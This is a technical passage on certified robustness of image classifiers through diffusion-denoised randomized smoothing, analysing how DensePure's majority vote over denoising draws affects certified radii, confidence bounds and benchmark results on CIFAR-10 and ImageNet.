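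The binomial formula is symmetric, so the table also covers values of q below ½. A vote at q = 0.4 is right as often as a vote at q = 0.6 is wrong, which is 32% of the time for 5 draws, 10% for 41 and 2% for 101. When q is below ½, more draws therefore make the vote more likely to be wrong. For the damaged copy of the panda photograph, where q is 0.3, a vote is right 16% of the time with 5 draws and only 0.4% with 40. A reliable vote on such a copy requires a higher q, which only a change to the denoiser, the classifier or the noise level can provide.

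The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the favourable case of this rule for juries in 1785. He wanted to show that larger juries decide better, and his result requires each juror to be right more often than wrong (Mattei and Garreau, 2023, *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*).

A collection of noisy copies usually includes some on each side of the threshold, so overall accuracy can rise and then fall as K grows. In one of Liu's examples, q is 0.9 for 70% of the cases and 0.4 for the other 30%. Accuracy is 75.0% with one draw and peaks at 78.9% with five, because the easy cases improve quickly. The hard cases get worse more slowly, and by 41 draws accuracy has fallen to 72.9%. With unlimited draws it is 70%, the share of cases in which the right label leads. In another example, accuracy falls from 75.0% with one draw to 73.8% with five, then eventually rises to 79.2%. The effect of a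 larger K therefore can't be inferred from a gain or loss measured at one value of K.

Mattei and Garreau found a similar mixture in a medical task. They trained a network to distinguish melanomas from benign skin lesions and made its predictions random by switching off different parts of it on each run. Overall accuracy showed no steady trend as they averaged more runs, but accuracy rose on the images that the full average classified correctly and fell on the others.

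### Judging a vote from its own counts

Nobody knows q for a new image, but the final vote counts indicate whether the winner is trustworthy. Cohen and colleagues use these counts in PREDICT, a procedure that labels an image by randomized smoothing without computing a certified radius.

1. Classify n noisy copies and find the two most frequent labels, with counts n_A and n_B.
2. Compute how often a fair coin, tossed n_A + n_B times, would give a split at least as uneven as n_A to n_B in either direction. This is the p-value of a two-sided binomial test.
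3. If the p-value is at most α, return the leading label. Otherwise, abstain.

The probability that PREDICT returns any label other than the truly most probable one is then at most α. Hung and Fithian (2016) proved in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* that testing only the top two labels is valid without any correction for the number of classes, even though the counts themselves determine which two labels are compared.

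PREDICT applies its test to labels from many noisy copies, but the test also works for K draws from one copy, because those labels are also independent. If the vote is 22 for "panda", 13 for "bear" and 5 for "dog", the evidence for "panda" is weak, because a fair coin tossed 35 times gives a split at least as uneven as 22 to 13 about 18% of the time. For a vote of 16, 14 and 10, the p-value is 0.86, so the leading label could easily have won by chance.

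If all 40 votes go to two labels, the split must be at least 27 to 13 to pass at α = 0.05 and at least 31 to 9 to pass at α = 0.001. At the stricter level, the classifier abstains very often on close copies. At q = 0.6, nearly 90% of 40-draw votes have the right winner, but about 98% would fail the stricter test. The test prevents many errors but discards even more correct answers, so it makes sense only where a wrong label is much worse than no label.

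A vote that passes shows which label the sampler is most likely to give for that copy, but that label may be wrong. A vote over many draws from the damaged panda copy, for example, would pass the test for "bear".

Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in copies reduced abstentions by a factor of three or four, close to √10 ≈ 3.2. We would expect this slow rate if the margins of real images vary smoothly down to zero.

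These rates are for ordinary images. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can make PREDICT abstain often, even within the radius where the smoothed label provably stays the same, by choosing a perturbation that makes the top two classes almost equally likely.

The guarantee also requires fixing the number of draws in advance. If someone repeats the test after every draw and stops at the first pass, each repeat adds to the overall chance of a false pass, so stopping early requires a different test.

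### Shared random seeds

The binomial formula holds only if the seeds are independent. In the extreme case, where a programming error gives all 40 draws the same seed, the vote is unanimous, as it is with one-shot denoising. It passes any test on its counts but is no more reliable than a single draw.

Partial repetition does less damage but is harder to notice. If 20 seeds each appear twice, every vote counts double and the result is the same as with 20 draws. At q = 0.6, reliability falls from 89.8% to 81.4%, while the test still uses a sample size of 40. Even one duplicate can do harm. Mattei and Garreau show that adding a copy of an existing member to an ensemble of two makes its average prediction worse under the usual convex measures of error. In a vote of three, a duplicated draw has two votes and decides the outcome alone.

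Draws can also share only part of their randomness, for example if a program reuses the noise from the first denoising step in every draw. More votes cannot then remove all of the error. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates the floor for a model in which each vote depends on a hidden Gaussian score, and the scores have correlation ρ. If each vote is right with probability q, the error of an unlimited vote is

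Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − q)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At q = 0.6, a correlation of only 0.1 leaves an error rate of 21%, however many votes there are. At a correlation of 0.01 the floor is about 0.6%.

All draws from one copy share the same Gaussian noise, so as draws per copy are added, the error rate across many copies also levels off, at the fraction of copies for which a wrong label is the most likely result.

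Using the same list of 40 different seeds for every image makes results reproducible and keeps the draws independent for ordinary inputs. But an attacker who knows the list can search for an input on which those draws fail. The input then depends on the seeds, so the binomial formula no longer applies.

### Voting and averaging class scores

A classifier normally gives every class a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1. A majority vote keeps only the top label from each draw, while soft voting averages the scores over the draws and returns the class with the highest average. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) points out that the two rules are equivalent for fully grown decision trees that classify their training data perfectly. More generally, they agree whenever every draw gives all of its score to one class, because a vote is an average of scores rounded to 0 or 1.

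Suppose three of five draws favour "bear" over "panda" by 0.55 to 0.45, and the other two favour "panda" by 0.95 to 0.05. The vote returns "bear", but averaging the scores returns "panda", with a mean of 0.65. Averaging does better here if the classifier's confidence is meaningful.

Averaging has the stronger theoretical justification. If the draws follow the true posterior and each score equals the true probability of the class given that image, the average score converges to the probability of the class given the noisy copy, by the law of total probability. The vote converges to the proportion of draws in which each class comes first. When the denoised images are ambiguous, the two methods can pick different classes, and the average then gives the best possible guess.

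Averaging can also need fewer draws, because voting rounds each score to 0 or 1, which adds noise. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a score that varies only slightly around ½. Once rounded, it has a variance of ¼, the largest possible. Rounding also widens the margin between classes, so the net effect depends on the scores. Suppose there are two classes and the true class's score is normally distributed with mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.1. A single draw then favours the true class 69% of the time. For 99% reliability, voting needs about 32 draws and averaging about 22.

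Voting works better than averaging when some draws are confidently wrong. If 70% of the draws give "panda" a score of 0.6 and the other 30% give it 0.05, the average is 0.435 and "bear" wins. A vote over many draws returns "panda", because each draw has only one vote, however extreme its score. This helps if denoising sometimes adds a clear detail from the wrong class, or if an attacker can push a few scores close to 0 or 1.

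An intermediate rule weights each draw's vote for its top label by that label's score. Nguyen and colleagues analyse this kind of rule, using scores from a separate model. With unlimited draws, the label with the largest product of frequency and mean score wins. For example, a label that appears in 30% of draws with a mean score of 0.9 beats one that appears in 40% with a mean score of 0.6 (0.27 against 0.24). The rule therefore helps if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, and harms accuracy if they tend to score lower.

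The threshold effect described above for votes also occurs when scores are averaged. Mattei and Garreau prove that more draws never worsen an average prediction under a convex measure such as cross-entropy, which penalises a low score for the true class. This holds even for images that the average misclassifies. The proof does not cover accuracy, which is not convex. If the true class does not have the highest mean score, enough draws will make the averaged label reliably wrong.

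With few draws, a majority vote is easier to test than an average of scores. Votes between two labels are yes-or-no trials, so the exact binomial test applies, but scores require a more general inequality. Delattre and colleagues recommend the empirical Bernstein inequality, which gives narrow intervals when the scores vary little but includes a term of 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)) for n samples. At α = 0.001, that term is negligible for the 100,000 noisy copies used for a certificate but about 0.45 for 40 draws. With two classes, an average over 40 draws would therefore have to exceed 0.95 to pass, even if all 40 scores were identical. A vote passes the binomial test at the same α with 31 of 40.

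## How the inner vote enters a robustness certificate

A vote over 40 draws almost always succeeds on a noisy copy with q = 0.8 and almost always fails on one with q = 0.3. An attacker changes the image before DensePure adds noise, so a robustness certificate has to cover all the noisy copies that an image can produce. The certificate depends on the inner vote only through p_A, the probability that a vote over K new draws on a new noisy copy returns the leading class.

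### From a probability to a radius

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives the certified radius as

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_B is the probability of the runner-up class, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, giving 0 for ½, 1.28 for 0.9 and 3.09 for 0.999.

In practice, Cohen and colleagues don't estimate p_B. All the other classes together have probability 1 − p_A, so the runner-up cannot have more. Putting 1 − p_A in place of p_B gives a simpler formula:

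R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

This radius is positive only if p_A exceeds ½. A label that wins inner votes with less than half of the draws must still win more than half of the inner votes to be certified. The simplification reduces the radius only slightly when the errors go mostly to one class. But if p_A were 0.45 and no other class had more than 0.05, the full formula would give a certified radius of 0.19 at σ = 0.25, while the simple one would give no certificate.

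The simple formula follows from a worst case. Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation of length r, which moves the centre of the cloud of noisy images by r/σ standard deviations. The most fragile classifier with a given p_A returns the leading class only on one side of a plane perpendicular to the perturbation, the side that the cloud moves away from. Those noisy images lose the largest proportion of their density. The plane starts Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, and the attack reduces that distance by r/σ. The leading class then has probability

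Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

which stays above ½ as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.320. Against a perturbation of length 0.25, the leading class keeps a probability of at least 61%. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.320 could change a single value in a CIFAR-10 image by 82 of its 255 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values by about 1.5 levels each.

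Cohen and colleagues prove that the two class probabilities alone are not enough to certify a larger radius, because for every longer perturbation, some classifier with the same probabilities changes its label. A particular classifier may still be much more robust than its certificate shows. For example, they construct one whose smoothed label is the same for every input, although the formula certifies a radius close to zero.

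### Measuring p_A

Cohen and colleagues call their certification procedure CERTIFY. Applied to DensePure, it works as follows.

1. Make N₀ noisy copies of the image, usually 100, and classify each one by a vote over K draws. The most frequent label becomes the candidate.
2. Make N new noisy copies, classify them in the same way, and count the number m that return the candidate.
3. From m and N, compute a lower bound on the candidate's probability that holds with confidence 1 − α.
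4. If the bound exceeds ½, return the candidate with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The second batch removes a selection bias. If a label came first partly by luck, its frequency in the first batch overstates its true probability. The second batch uses new noise, so the label's frequency there is unbiased. If step 1 picks a label whose true probability is below ½, step 4 abstains with probability at least 1 − α.

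Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard confidence bound from 1934, which Voráček writes as

bound = the smallest p for which P(Binomial(N, p) ≥ m) > α

If the true probability were below the lower bound, a count of m or higher would occur with probability at most α. Suppose 8,640 of 10,000 copies return "panda". At α = 0.001, the bound is 0.853, so the certified radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.262. Using the raw share of 0.864 would give a radius of 0.275. At this α, an image needs about 5,155 matching votes out of 10,000 to receive any certificate.

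The error rate α limits the chance that CERTIFY returns a radius within which the smoothed label can change. The usual settings have hardly changed since 2019. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) still uses α = 0.001 and N₀ = 100, with N = 10,000 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Why the certificate is valid for any K

For a noisy image z, let h(z) be the probability that a vote over K draws from z returns the leading class. h(z) is 0 or 1 for a deterministic classifier but can lie in between for a random one. In either case, p_A is the average of h over the distribution of noisy images.

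The proof by Cohen and colleagues applies directly to h because it requires only that h lie between 0 and 1. Among all such functions with the same average, the one whose average falls most when the cloud moves is still the function that equals 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. The certificate is therefore valid for any fixed number of draws, whether one or 40.

The certificate remains valid even if the draws don't follow the true posterior, the diffusion model is poor, or a programming error repeats seeds within a vote. Such flaws can lower p_A, but the outer count measures p_A with the flaws included. The certificate doesn't depend on the theorems about the reverse process, which only help explain why p_A may be high.

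A program may use the same 40 seeds for every noisy copy. The vote is then a deterministic function of the copy, which the theorem also covers. The certificate holds even against an attacker who knows the seeds, but it applies only to the classifier that uses them. The Gaussian noise must still be new and independent for every copy.

The same argument applies to other randomized classifiers. In *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025), each trial adds new Gaussian noise to the image and the network's weights, and adds one label to the count. In DensePure, the random seeds of the K draws take the place of the weight noise.

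K, the number of draws in each inner vote, is part of the classifier being certified. N, the number of noisy copies, does not affect which label is truly the most probable, so a system can use more copies for one image than for another. If the system chooses K separately for each image, an attacked image may get a different K from the original, and a certificate for votes over 40 draws does not cover a label from votes over five. An inner vote can stop early without invalidating the certificate if the decision to stop depends only on the noisy copy and its own draws, because the whole vote is then still one random function of that copy.

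The certificate covers the most probable label over many noisy copies, not the result of a single DensePure run. With p_A = 0.9, one run in ten returns a different label even on an unattacked image.

### How K changes p_A

With two classes, p_A is the probability that a majority vote over K draws is right, averaged over noisy copies. For each copy, this is a binomial probability that depends on q, the chance that a single draw is right. For K = 1, p_A is the average of q. As K grows, p_A approaches the share of copies with q above ½.

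Suppose 90% of an image's noisy copies have q = 0.8, and the noise damages the other 10% so badly that they have q = 0.3. A single draw gives p_A = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. With five draws, the vote is right 94.2% of the time on the good copies and 16.3% on the damaged ones, so p_A rises to 0.864. With unlimited draws, the vote is right on every good copy and wrong on every damaged one, so p_A is 0.90.

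For another image, the true class trails in 60% of the copies, with q = 0.45, and leads in the other 40%, with q = 0.95. A single draw gives p_A = 0.65, but a majority vote over unlimited draws gives 0.40.

| K | p_A, first image | Radius at σ = 0.25 | p_A, second image | Radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.169 | 0.650 | 0.096 |
| 5 | 0.864 | 0.275 | 0.644 | 0.092 |
| 11 | 0.897 | 0.317 | 0.620 | 0.076 |
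| 41 | 0.900 | 0.321 | 0.555 | 0.035 |
| 101 | 0.900 | 0.320 | 0.494 | none |
| unlimited | 0.900 | 0.320 | 0.400 | none |

These radii assume that p_A is known exactly. Voting nearly doubles the radius of the first image, and most of the gain comes from the first few draws. The second image loses its certificate at a little over 90 draws. With unlimited draws, the wrong class has a probability of 0.60, and CERTIFY would return it with a radius of about 0.063. That certificate would be correct in that no smaller perturbation changes the label, but the label is wrong, so the image would not count towards certified accuracy.

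In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that taking five votes per noisy copy instead of one mostly raised certified accuracy on ImageNet but tended to lower clean accuracy. They propose that voting concentrates the labels from each copy on its leading class, with the same two effects: it strengthens the right label on easy images and can favour a wrong one on hard images.

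The same gain in p_A enlarges the certified radius more when p_A is already high. At σ = 0.25, an increase from 0.75 to 0.76 adds 0.008 to the radius, while an increase from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.068. Voting can therefore enlarge a certificate considerably by removing rare errors, provided that they come from randomness in the denoising draws rather than from noise damage to the copies being denoised.

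The second image also shows why a certificate for a small K does not carry over to the ideal vote over unlimited draws. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, study a similar problem, in which an imperfect model sorts another model's answers into two classes. If the sorting model errs at a rate ε below ½, they correct the measured lower bound B to

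(B − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

This is never lower than B when B exceeds ½, so it is safe to ignore the sorting errors. The same reasoning does not allow us to treat a single draw as an imperfect reading of the ideal vote, because their proof assumes the same error rate for both classes. In the second image, a single draw disagrees with the ideal vote 45% of the time on one kind of copy and 5% on the other. Both rates are below ½, yet single draws return the true class 65% of the time and the ideal vote only 40%. The certificate covers the vote that the program actually ran, with the K it used.

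### Why each copy counts once

With N = 2,500 and K = 40, the classifier produces 100,000 labels. Entering them all into the Clopper–Pearson formula as separate trials would be a mistake, even though it would give a narrower interval.

The average of the pooled labels estimates p_A for a single draw, but the certificate needs p_A for a vote over 40 draws. For the second image, about 65% of the pooled labels are right, which would certify a radius of 0.093. A vote over 40 draws is right only 56% of the time on that image, so its true p_A supports a radius of 0.037.

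Pooling also fails as an estimate of the single-draw probability, because labels from the same copy share its Gaussian noise and are not independent. If we take only ten noisy copies of the first image and 10,000 draws from each, there is a 35% chance that none of the copies is damaged. About 80% of the labels are then right, and the formula gives a lower bound of about 0.796, although the true probability is 0.75. The bound would therefore be wrong at least a third of the time, instead of the intended once in a thousand.

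Let ρ be the share of the variance in single labels that comes from differences between copies. With K draws per copy, the variance of the pooled average is 1 + (K − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent labels. For the first image, ρ is 0.12, so with 40 draws per copy the factor is 5.7. The 100,000 labels therefore give as much information about the average of q as roughly 17,600 independent ones.

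Xiao and colleagues avoid both errors by entering only the winner of each inner vote into the count.

### The largest radius that N copies can certify

Even a perfect classifier has a limited certified radius, because a finite number of trials cannot prove that it never fails. If all N copies return the candidate, the probability in the Clopper–Pearson formula is pᴺ. Setting it equal to α gives a lower bound of α^(1/N), so the largest possible radius is

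R_max = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

| N | Lower bound at α = 0.001 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

K does not appear in the formula, so a unanimous set of 10,000 votes has the same ceiling whether each vote used one draw or 40. Increasing N tenfold, from 10,000 copies to 100,000, raises the ceiling by only 0.15 at σ = 0.25. The ceiling also rises in direct proportion to σ, but more noise usually lowers p_A.

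Certifying a radius just below the ceiling requires nearly all inner votes to agree. A radius of 0.75 at σ = 0.25 equals three standard deviations and requires a lower bound of 0.99865 on p_A. With 10,000 copies, at least 9,997 inner votes must agree, while with 100,000 copies about 100 may differ. An image with p_A = 0.9995 would average five differing votes in 10,000 copies, so it would pass only about a quarter of the time. With 100,000 copies it would average 50 differing votes and almost always pass.

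The ceiling also explains why published curves of certified accuracy drop suddenly to zero at a certain radius. Voráček softens this drop with a randomized version of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses a random number W between 0 and 1. When all N copies agree, the bound becomes (α/W)^(1/N) instead of α^(1/N). Its error rate is exactly α, while the ordinary bound's is usually below α. Voráček proves that no valid interval for such counts excludes wrong values more often. But the typical gain is small. With W = ½, N = 10,000 and σ = 0.25, the ceiling rises from 0.80 to 0.81.

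### Dividing a fixed number of draws between K and N

If every draw takes the same number of denoising steps, the compute needed for certification is proportional to N × K, apart from the small first batch. For a fixed amount of compute, more draws per copy therefore mean fewer copies. The next table compares ways to divide 100,000 draws for the first image, assuming the counts match their expected values.

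| K | N | p_A | Certified radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.750 | 0.165 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 0.864 | 0.266 |
| 11 | 9,091 | 0.897 | 0.303 |
| 21 | 4,762 | 0.902 | 0.304 |
| 41 | 2,439 | 0.900 | 0.294 |
| 101 | 990 | 0.900 | 0.278 |

The best choice is somewhere between 11 and 21 draws, but the exact value hardly matters. Beyond that range, p_A has stopped rising, so taking more draws from fewer copies only widens the confidence interval. (At K = 21, p_A is slightly above its limit of 0.90 because a few votes on damaged copies still go the right way.)

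Reducing N shrinks the radius only a little when p_A is well below 1. With K = 5, cutting N from 100,000 copies to 1,000 lowers this image's radius by 13%, from 0.271 to 0.236. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, similarly found that using ten to a hundred times fewer samples commonly reduced the radius by about 20% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The computation saved can go toward a larger K.

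Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, compared two uses of a computing budget, adding separately trained networks to an ensemble and adding noisy copies of the input. They fitted a statistical model to the outputs of 50 small networks on one CIFAR-10 image to predict the certified radius. Starting from one network and 1,000 noisy copies, using all 50 networks raised the expected radius by 191%, while using 50 times as many copies raised it by only 28%. More copies only tighten the lower bound on p_A, whereas a better base classifier raises p_A itself.

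Their ensembles average the networks' raw class scores instead of taking a vote, and the members are fixed networks rather than random draws. But the benefit of adding members is limited, as is the benefit of adding draws in the inner vote. With k members whose outputs have correlation ζ, the ensemble's variance is (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k times that of one member, and this ratio approaches ζ as k grows. The predicted 191% gain applies to an image that the average network classifies correctly. If the average favours a wrong class, lower variance reduces the probability of the right one, as it does for the second image above.

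Horváth and colleagues also tested real ensembles on CIFAR-10 against single networks with the same total number of network runs. The extra noisy copies of the input helped the single network only marginally for most radii. It did better than the ensemble only at radii too large for the ensemble to certify with its smaller N.

Extra copies increase the certified radius more than voting does when p_A is already very close to 1. Suppose that every copy has the same q, only slightly below 1. A vote over five draws is then almost never wrong, and 20,000 unanimous copies certify a radius of 0.848 at σ = 0.25. Using the same total of 100,000 draws as single draws, each on its own copy, certifies a larger radius only if at most about 17 of them are wrong. If none are wrong, the radius is 0.95.

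N also takes priority when the target radius is above the ceiling. Certifying a radius of 0.9 at σ = 0.25 takes at least 43,400 noisy copies, even if every vote agrees, so a budget of 100,000 draws limits K to at most 2. Extra draws per copy also don't help when the remaining errors come from copies in which a wrong class leads, and they do harm on images like the second one.

The right K therefore depends on how q varies between copies, which p_A alone does not show. Two images can both have p_A = 0.75 with a single draw, one because every copy has q = 0.75 and the other because q is 1 in three quarters of the copies and 0 in the rest. As K grows, voting raises the first image's p_A toward 1 and leaves the second's at 0.75. A pilot run with several draws from each of a few dozen copies can distinguish such cases. The pilot should use images separate from those being certified, and the K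 chosen from it should then be the same for every certified image.

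## Certification experiments: what voting added

Whether voting enlarges certificates depends on how q varies between noisy copies of real photographs. Xiao and colleagues tested this by certifying 500 test images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used K = 40 draws of b = 10 steps each, with N = 100,000 noisy copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on ImageNet.

The baseline was the one-shot method of Carlini and colleagues, run with the same N and the same networks. The CIFAR-10 networks were a diffusion model with 50 million parameters and a classifier with 97.9% accuracy on clean test images. The ImageNet networks were a larger diffusion model and BEiT, a classifier with 88.6% accuracy. Both classifiers are transformers, and much of their accuracy here comes from training on a larger image collection.

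### Certified accuracy against the one-shot baseline

The table gives certified accuracy in percent, using the best of the three noise levels at each radius.

| Dataset | Radius | One-shot | DensePure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 73.8 | 76.6 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 56.2 | 64.6 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 41.6 | 50.4 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 37.4 | 6.4 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 74.0 | 77.8 | 3.8 |
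| ImageNet | 1.0 | 59.8 | 67.0 | 7.2 |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 47.0 | 54.6 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 31.0 | 42.2 | 11.2 |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 19.0 | 25.8 | 6.8 |

At radius 0, an image counts if it receives the right label with a certificate of any size. At this radius on CIFAR-10, DensePure was two images behind at σ = 0.25 and three behind at σ = 0.5, but it gained 5.6 points at σ = 1.0. On ImageNet, it gained between 2.0 and 3.2 points.

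The CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.25 resemble the example in which voting nearly doubled an image's radius. A certificate at radius 0 requires p_A to be just above ½, while one at radius 0.5 requires about 0.98. The share of images that passed the lower threshold hardly changed, from 88.0% with one-shot denoising to 87.6% with DensePure, but 42 more of the 500 images passed the higher threshold with DensePure. It mostly helped images whose labels were already usually correct, making them almost always correct.

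DensePure's gain on CIFAR-10 depends on the baseline. At radius 0.5, Carlini and colleagues reported 63.0% over the whole test set, while Xiao and colleagues got 56.2% in their rerun. DensePure gains 8.4 points over the rerun but only 1.6 over the original figure. With 500 images, the standard error is about two points, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the baselines. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, ran the one-shot method with the same networks and got 57.0%. They used only 10,000 copies per image, which lowers the result by about one point at this radius, so their result supports the lower baseline.

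On ImageNet the discrepancy is reversed. The original one-shot figures, 71.1% at radius 0.5 and 29.5% at radius 2.0, are lower than those in the rerun, so DensePure's lead over them is larger. Chen and colleagues list DensePure's CIFAR-10 figures unchanged in their 2024 comparison.

### More votes and more steps

Xiao and colleagues then varied K while keeping b at 10. Certified accuracy rose with K and nearly levelled off at 40, so they chose that value. The pattern was similar on both datasets and at all three noise levels.

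Votes on individual images can still be changing when the curve is level. The curve counts images above a few chosen radii, so it misses any change that does not cross one of them. At σ = 0.25, for example, an image whose p_A rises from 0.90 to 0.95 has its radius increase from 0.32 to 0.41, but a plot for radii 0.25 and 0.5 does not show the change. Gains on some images can also cancel out losses on others. Some losses come late, as with the image in the previous section that loses its certificate only after about 90 draws.

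More denoising steps raised certified accuracy with a majority vote but lowered it with a single draw. Xiao and colleagues suggest that extra steps improve the images but also add randomness, which makes a draw more likely to end in the wrong class.

The spread of the draws can explain both results. A two-step draw receives fresh noise once, so draws from the same copy stay close together and q is usually near 0 or 1. A ten-step draw receives fresh noise nine times, so draws from the same copy spread out more. They also follow the true posterior more closely, so the right class can lead in copies where a sampler with fewer steps puts a wrong class ahead. The following numbers are invented to show the effect.

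| | b = 2 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in which the right class leads | 80%, with q = 0.95 | 88%, with q = 0.8 |
| Other copies | 20%, with q = 0.05 | 12%, with q = 0.3 |
| Single draw is right | 77% | 74% |
| Vote over 40 draws is right | 80% | 88% |

The wider spread hurts a single draw because a single draw's accuracy is the average of q. Voting removes most of the spread and keeps the benefit of the better sampler. In this example, going from two steps to ten reduces the certified radius at σ = 0.25 from 0.18 to 0.16 for a single draw, but raises it from 0.21 to 0.29 for the vote.

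### Separating the votes from the steps

In the main comparison, one-shot denoising uses one step and one vote, while DensePure uses ten steps and 40 votes. Part of the gain could therefore come from better images from the extra steps rather than from voting.

Carlini and colleagues found evidence for this when they tested a deterministic sampler, which takes several steps but adds no noise between them. They measured how often a classifier correctly labels a single denoised copy of a CIFAR-10 image. At σ = 1.0, the sampler raised this accuracy from 50.8% to 54.0% with the transformer, and from 35.8% to 53.8% with Wide-ResNet, an older convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-10. There was no vote, so the whole gain came from the extra steps. Blurry one-shot images evidently reduce Wide-ResNet's accuracy much more than the transformer's.

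DensePure's gains are also larger with Wide-ResNet. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.75, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50%, compared with 37% for one-shot denoising. On ImageNet, with a similar network, the figures were 61% and 48%. Sharper images probably account for a good part of these gains, but measuring their contribution would require a comparison with the deterministic sampler at the same noise level and radius.

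Shpilevskiy and colleagues isolated the effect of the vote by running DensePure with one draw and with five on 250 ImageNet images. The table shows the percentage of images certified at radius 0.

| σ | One-shot | DensePure, 1 draw | DensePure, 5 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 62.0 | 57.6 | 61.6 |
| 1.5 | 38.4 | 40.0 | 45.6 |
| 2.0 | 26.8 | 25.6 | 31.2 |

A majority vote over five draws scored 4.0 to 5.6 points higher than a single draw. At σ = 1.0, this gain only made up for the points lost to the random steps. At the higher noise levels, DensePure with five votes was 7.2 and 4.4 points ahead of one-shot denoising. Each image counts for 0.4 points, so these leads amount to 18 and 11 images.

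At σ = 1.5, clean accuracy, which also counts correct labels without a certificate, fell from 58.0% with one draw to 55.2% with five. Most images that voting affected already had the right label and went from an abstention to a certificate.

The same experiment included an alternative that avoids most of the extra randomness. Shpilevskiy and colleagues start from pure noise and pull each denoising step towards the input image, while tracking how much information about the input they have used. That total determines the certificate. Once it reaches its limit, they finish with a one-shot step instead of further random ones. Without voting, this method certified 61.2%, 44.8% and 31.2% of images at the three noise levels, almost the same as DensePure with five votes. DensePure still did better at larger radii, but its advantage shrank as the noise increased.

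### Whether more noisy copies would close the gap

At the same N, DensePure uses more compute than the baseline because it makes 40 × 10 = 400 denoiser calls per noisy copy instead of one. With the same number of calls, the baseline could use 4 million noisy copies per ImageNet image.

More copies only tighten the lower bound on p_A. To certify a radius of 2.0 at σ = 1.0 with 10,000 copies, an image typically needs an exact radius of 2.09, meaning the radius its true p_A would give. With 4 million copies, 2.004 is enough. The extra copies would therefore add only images whose exact radius is between 2.004 and 2.09. The baseline's accuracy falls from 40.6% at radius 1.5 to 31.0% at radius 2.0. At that rate, about 1.6% of images should fall in this range.

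The same estimate for other radii gives the following results, in percentage points.

| Dataset, σ and radius | DensePure's lead | Estimated gain from 400 times as many copies |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25, radius 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25, radius 0.75 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0, radius 2.0 | 11.2 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0, radius 3.0 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

These figures are rough because they assume that accuracy falls steadily between the published radii. They suggest that extra copies would close little of the gap except near the ceiling on the certified radius, where they might close half of it. Extra copies would also raise that ceiling, from 0.80 to 1.16 at σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, and give the baseline some certificates at radii where neither method now has any.

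DensePure's advantage is therefore mostly a real improvement in p_A. The baseline's unused compute would be better spent on improving its own p_A.

### Training the classifier on denoised images

Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raises p_A without adding denoiser calls at test time. Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers on one-shot denoised CIFAR-10 training images. The transformer's certified accuracy rose from 63.0% to 65.5% at radius 0.5 and from 32.1% to 35.5% at radius 1.0. DensePure reaches 64.6% and 37.4% at these radii with 400 times as many denoiser calls. Wide-ResNet gained more than the transformer, rising from 55.7% to 63.8% and from 26.1% to 36.4% at the same radii.

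*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* explains why this training helps. If ε is the noise in an image and ε̂ is the network's estimate of it, one-shot denoising returns

x̂₀ = x + √((1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ) · (ε − ε̂)

The classifier thus receives the clean image plus a scaled copy of the estimation error, which ordinary training images don't contain. The scaling factor increases with the noise level.

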